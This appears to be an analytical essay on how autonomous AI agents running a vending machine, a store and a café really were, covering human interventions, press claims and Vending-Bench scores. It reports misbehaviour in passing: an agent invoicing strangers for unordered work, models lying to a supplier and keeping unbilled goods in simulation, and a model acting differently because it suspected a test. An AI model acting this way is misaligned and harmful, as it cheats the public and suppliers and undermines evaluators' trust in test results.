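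Correcting an agent's decisions reduces its credit more than carrying goods for it does, because a sensible price set after a customer objects is partly the customer's work. The agent should keep most of the credit for finding and pricing products, which Anthropic judged that Claudius did reliably in phase two. It should get less credit for handling price cuts, refunds and strange requests, where people made many of the known corrections. Agents still handled these unevenly in 2026. Petersson recalled that Gemini had given a café customer a 99% discount. GPT later refused to give anything free to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, though Petersson thought the offer might have been a good deal.

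### No human decision-makers

A claim of autonomy can mean only that nobody at Andon Labs picks the candles or writes the café's menu, or it can mean, more strongly, that no person makes or overrules any decision that matters to the business.

Having people carry crates is compatible with both versions of the autonomy claim, but human interventions count heavily against the strong one. Anthropic's overseers took the chief executive's job back from an employee. Andon Labs replaced the model that ran the café and prompted Luna to reconsider a clerk's future. In an ordinary chain of shops, an owner or head office above the store managers makes decisions like these.

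The mild version fits the store and the café fairly well. How well depends on how often people stepped in, and the available descriptions are too vague to settle that. In its own post for the store, Luna mentioned dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. If it made 40 a day and people shaped three a week, their share was about 1%. But "most" would also be accurate if people shaped 19 a day, and then it would be misleading to call Luna the only decision-maker.

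The number of interventions and the importance of each one both matter. An agent that makes 99 good decisions and then tries to sell laptops for $5 still needs a person to catch that mistake.

### Earning money without willing partners

In its account of phase one, Anthropic described an AI that could make money with no human help, and also upgrade itself, as "a striking new actor" in the economy and in politics. Andon Labs gave the kind of help that counts against such autonomy, unlike a customer who buys a soda for the usual reasons, because it signed leases, opened bank accounts and employed clerks knowing that an AI would be in charge.

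Legal standing and willing helpers therefore matter most to claims of autonomy. If Andon Labs withdrew, Luna would lose its premises, staff and bank account on the same day, even if it had set good prices. Physical work matters less, because an agent with money can often hire strangers to do it.

Agents can get strangers to pay them. One of Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations accepted $250 for an advertising slot, according to Petersson. In the 77-hour contest between AI-run web businesses, customers made 12 purchases worth $825.91. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, all through Google's advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, against roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. Together, the 15 businesses still lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

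A harsher trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), produced no sales. Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors to their sites. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted the run and voided every invoice.

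People had to intervene there to protect the public, which may have lowered the agent's income, since a careless recipient might have paid. Such a payment would have been poor evidence of business skill but somewhat better evidence that an AI can get money from people who never agreed to help it, which is one reason to worry about this claim.

In both contests, a company supplied the bank accounts and payment processing. No trial has shown whether an agent could get these for itself, so the trials should be treated as almost no evidence that it could. An agent might still manage it by finding somebody who would sign for it without asking many questions, especially since Luna did not always tell job applicants what it was.

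### What people said in public

The boldest claims of autonomy usually came from the press. Lichtenberg wrote in *Fortune* that the premise of the Anthropic machine was to let an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". A year earlier, Anthropic had described the premise as one in which "humans were instructed about what to order and stock by an AI system". This description fits the published setup much better.

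Good Morning America said Luna ran the San Francisco store "completely", but the same article reported that the founders had signed the lease and that their own team had done the shop work at first. PYMNTS wrote that Mona had "full operational authority" over a café whose lease Andon Labs had signed. *World's first AI store manager*, the page for a September 2026 episode of Kim Komando's radio show, incorrectly said Luna had used its money to sign a lease.

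Petersson's statements are more defensible. His phrase about zero human "decision-makers" allows for human labor, as Lichtenberg explained, adding that Andon Labs formally employed the store's workers. But when Petersson was speaking in June 2026, the company had already been approving the store's larger purchases, so the phrase is accurate only in a weaker sense.

He also told *Fortune* that the vending machine had been doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He estimated that AI was zero years from replacing everyone in a vending machine company, two years from doing so at a company like Walmart and five years in health care. The vending estimate is wrong if taken literally, because people still had to fill the machines. It may be right about management, but nobody has published the results of a human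 running the same fridge for the same customers.

As further evidence, Petersson noted that the café in Sweden had passed an inspection by the labor authorities. This is stronger evidence about the business than about Mona, since inspectors look at workplace conditions and Andon Labs had every reason to make sure those were legal.

### In what sense the labor was hidden

The companies mostly disclosed what kinds of work people did. Anthropic published the prompt that offered physical labor by the hour, admitted that Andon Labs had posed as the wholesaler, and thanked by name the people who filled the fridges. Andon Labs announced that it had reminded Luna to look up the attendance policy. In the launch post that blooloop quotes, Andon Labs called the store "a controlled experiment" and promised to monitor every interaction. These disclosures make it unlikely that either company was trying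 to pass off human work as the AI's.

Neither company disclosed how much work people did. Anthropic wrote in its account of phase two that the agents needed a great deal of human support, but not whether that took two hours a week or 20. It counted how often the chief executive agent refused a request, but published no count of how often people intervened.

The help was least visible to anyone who read only the headlines.

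### Four tests for an act of help

For any single act of help, four questions bring out what it takes away from the agent:

- Did the agent ask for it?
- Could the agent have bought it on the open market?
- Did the helper supply judgment, or only carry out a decision?
- Would the shop have failed without it?

| Help | Asked for? | On the market? | Judgment? | Shop would have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
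| Restocking | Usually | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Purchase approval in phase two | Only because it had to | Placing orders, yes; a trusted veto, less easily | Unknown, and probably varied | Yes, since the agent could not pay |
| The onion warning | No | Legal advice, yes | Yes | No |
| The reminder before the dismissal | No | A calendar alert, yes | Yes | No |

Restocking is the easiest kind of help to reconcile with claims of autonomy. The shop depended on it, since an empty fridge earns nothing, but the person restocking was following Claudius's order. AI agents can also hire people for such work through RentAHuman, a website that advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though many may be inactive, and suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. The store in San Francisco is better evidence that an agent can hire help, because Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed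 them by phone and paid them when they had finished. A stranger might still have had trouble getting past reception at Anthropic, so the office fridge depended somewhat more on insiders than the table suggests.

Purchase approval is harder to classify. Claudius asked for approval before every purchase in phase two, but Anthropic gave it no other way to buy anything, so its requests don't show that it knew when it needed advice. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the approvers used their own judgment.

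The agents could have paid a lawyer to check the onion contract, though an hour of legal advice would probably have cost more than the $260 worth of onions involved. But they didn't recognize that the contract needed checking, and an agent can't buy advice without recognizing a need for it. Human judgment that the agent didn't request should therefore count against a claim of autonomy more than any other kind of help, even though the shop could easily have survived the onion contract.

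Ordinary scheduling software could have replaced part of the reminder to Luna, since it can flag a clerk's third late arrival. But Andon Labs, the store's owner, also gave an opinion by asking whether the clerk was really the right fit. The store had already run for months with the late clerk, so it could have stayed open without the reminder.

In these four cases, the shops needed human help to stay open, but that help required little judgment or an unknown amount. They did not depend on the help that clearly required judgment. If autonomy is measured only by whether a shop would have failed without help, the agent is marked down because it can't do physical work, and its poor sense of when something is wrong is missed. Measuring only how much judgment people supplied makes the agent seem ready to trade by itself, even though it can't legally rent a room.

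Human judgment and initiative matter most when assessing the claim that a shop needs no human decision-makers. For the claim that an agent can earn money on its own, the market test is more useful because it considers whether the agent could buy the help it receives. Legal standing does badly on this test. Companies sell incorporation services and office leases to people and other companies, so an agent needs a person's help to buy the services that would replace that person.

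Assessing each human correction separately can also understate how much a shop depended on help, because the shop might survive without any one correction but fail without all of them. If corrections prevented ten bad deals that would each have lost $150, a shop with $1,000 could have absorbed any one of those losses but not all ten.

### "Owners hire hands too"

Defenders of the agents can point out that hardly any business owner works alone. A café owner employs baristas and a vending operator pays someone to drive the route, yet we still say that they run their businesses. It seems unfair to demand that an AI do without the help that human managers get. Luna also hired its own clerks, painters and furniture builder. The founders said they watched the hiring without intervening, even when Luna turned down applicants they would have chosen.

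Many of the helpers were unusually patient and well informed. Andon Labs kept filling the fridge even after Claudius dismissed the company. Anthropic's employees knew that they were dealing with a language model that invented facts and gave in to pressure, so some of them watched for those mistakes. An ordinary stocker would have had no particular reason to question a strange instruction.

Most importantly, many of the people who helped worked for the company running the experiment. Luna could not lose its clerks by failing to pay them, because Andon Labs guaranteed their wages. A human owner has to earn workers' loyalty or keep finding the money to pay them, which is a large part of what makes running a small business difficult.

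This reply can be taken too far, since many human owners have a spouse or parent who does the books unpaid. The experimenters were also in some ways worse helpers than ordinary staff would have been, because they let bad purchases through to see what would happen.

The comparison with human owners therefore works well for Luna's painters, who were strangers doing a paid job, but badly for people who rescued Claudius from a mistake it hadn't noticed. Andon Labs could test how much this difference matters by hiring an outside firm to stock a machine on ordinary terms. The firm's workers should know that their client is an AI and be free to quit if it treats them badly, but they need not know its typical mistakes.

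### Vending-Bench, where nobody comes to the rescue

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, has no human helpers. In the February 2025 paper on the original version, Petersson reported that a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some failed runs, in which agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

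In a real shop, somebody would have written to the agent long before that, though the message might not have helped. Claudius came out of its identity confusion in 2025 while people were still writing to it, but Anthropic reports that Claudius itself realized it was April Fools' Day and then invented a meeting that explained the confusion. It is unclear whether it would have recovered faster or more slowly without their messages.

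The paper also found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up. This is a reason to be careful with Andon Labs' later explanation for forgotten orders at the café. Losing old messages can certainly make an agent order twice, but agents also failed for other reasons.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that draws on problems with the real machines. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location, and operates for one simulated year. Its instructions say that the company "will not provide any additional help or support". The agent's score is its final bank balance.

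The newest dollar scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, posted on September 24, 2026. The last column compares them with about $63,000, which is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach in the same year, as reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
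|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

These scores are good evidence that agents can now make routine decisions for a long time without a person stepping in to fix problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, multiplied its starting money by 31 over thousands of messages.

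But the human estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's view that people could hardly do better. The best model in his 2026 talk, Claude Opus 4.7, made $10,937, about 17% of that estimate. He could plausibly reply that a typical person would do much worse than a strong strategy, or that an office fridge has a lower profit ceiling than the simulated machine. Still, his company's estimate implies that a skilled human would make several times more profit from a vending machine than any model has.

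No one stops the agents from behaving badly in the simulations, either. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had billed it for. In the real shops, staff who read the agent's email might have stopped this, and a wholesaler who found out might have closed the account. Some of the simulated profit may therefore depend on having no staff to intervene and no suppliers who remember past dealings.

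Models may also treat the simulation as a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th and suspected throughout the year that it was taking an exam. It remembered details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it placed such small orders that it missed wholesale prices. Its low rank may reflect this suspicion as much as its ability to run a shop.

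Vending-Bench is a simulation, so nobody has to fill shelves or sign a lease. This hardly matters for judging routine decisions, but the scores are no evidence that an AI could earn money without willing partners, because the simulation provides the bank account, the location and the right to trade before the first day.

### What a trial should log

In a real shop, someone has to deliberately record the work people do, because carrying a crate or making a phone call doesn't show up in the agent's history. A simulation doesn't need this extra record, since only the agent acts.

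Bottleneck Labs has already shown how to log the agent's side of a trial. It saved screenshots, tracked every message, tool call and piece of reasoning, and published the full records for download. On the human side, Faisal's article on the web contest reports that GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help. A complete log would also include what happened to each request.

For a shop, the log should contain at least:

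- **Each act of help:** who did it, how many minutes it took, whether the agent asked and what it paid.
- **Each purchase request:** what the agent wanted, whether a person approved, changed or refused it, and why.
- **Each correction:** what the agent was about to do, what the person wrote, and whether the message contained a new fact or only expressed doubt.
- **Mistakes that people noticed and let stand**, with the reason.
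- **Changes to the agent:** the date of every new model, prompt, tool or reset, and what the agent still remembered afterward.
- **Outside backing:** who signed the contracts, who guaranteed the wages and who paid each bill.
- **Customers and helpers:** whether each one was an invited tester, an employee of the experimenter or a stranger.

The entries can be short. The one for the onion contract could read "not asked, five minutes, new legal fact, $260 deal, agent canceled." Staff could fill in most of this with a Slack form, and the companies could publish weekly totals without exposing private messages.

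Even a perfect log can't show what an agent would have done if nobody had corrected it. To test this on small mistakes, the companies could use a program that randomly tells people to stay silent one time in five when they are about to correct an error worth less than, say, $20. The agent would sometimes notice the problem itself and sometimes lose the money. After a few hundred cases, Andon Labs could estimate how often its people's corrections had prevented a loss, at a cost of at most $20 per withheld correction. It should still correct every expensive mistake and any that could hurt someone.
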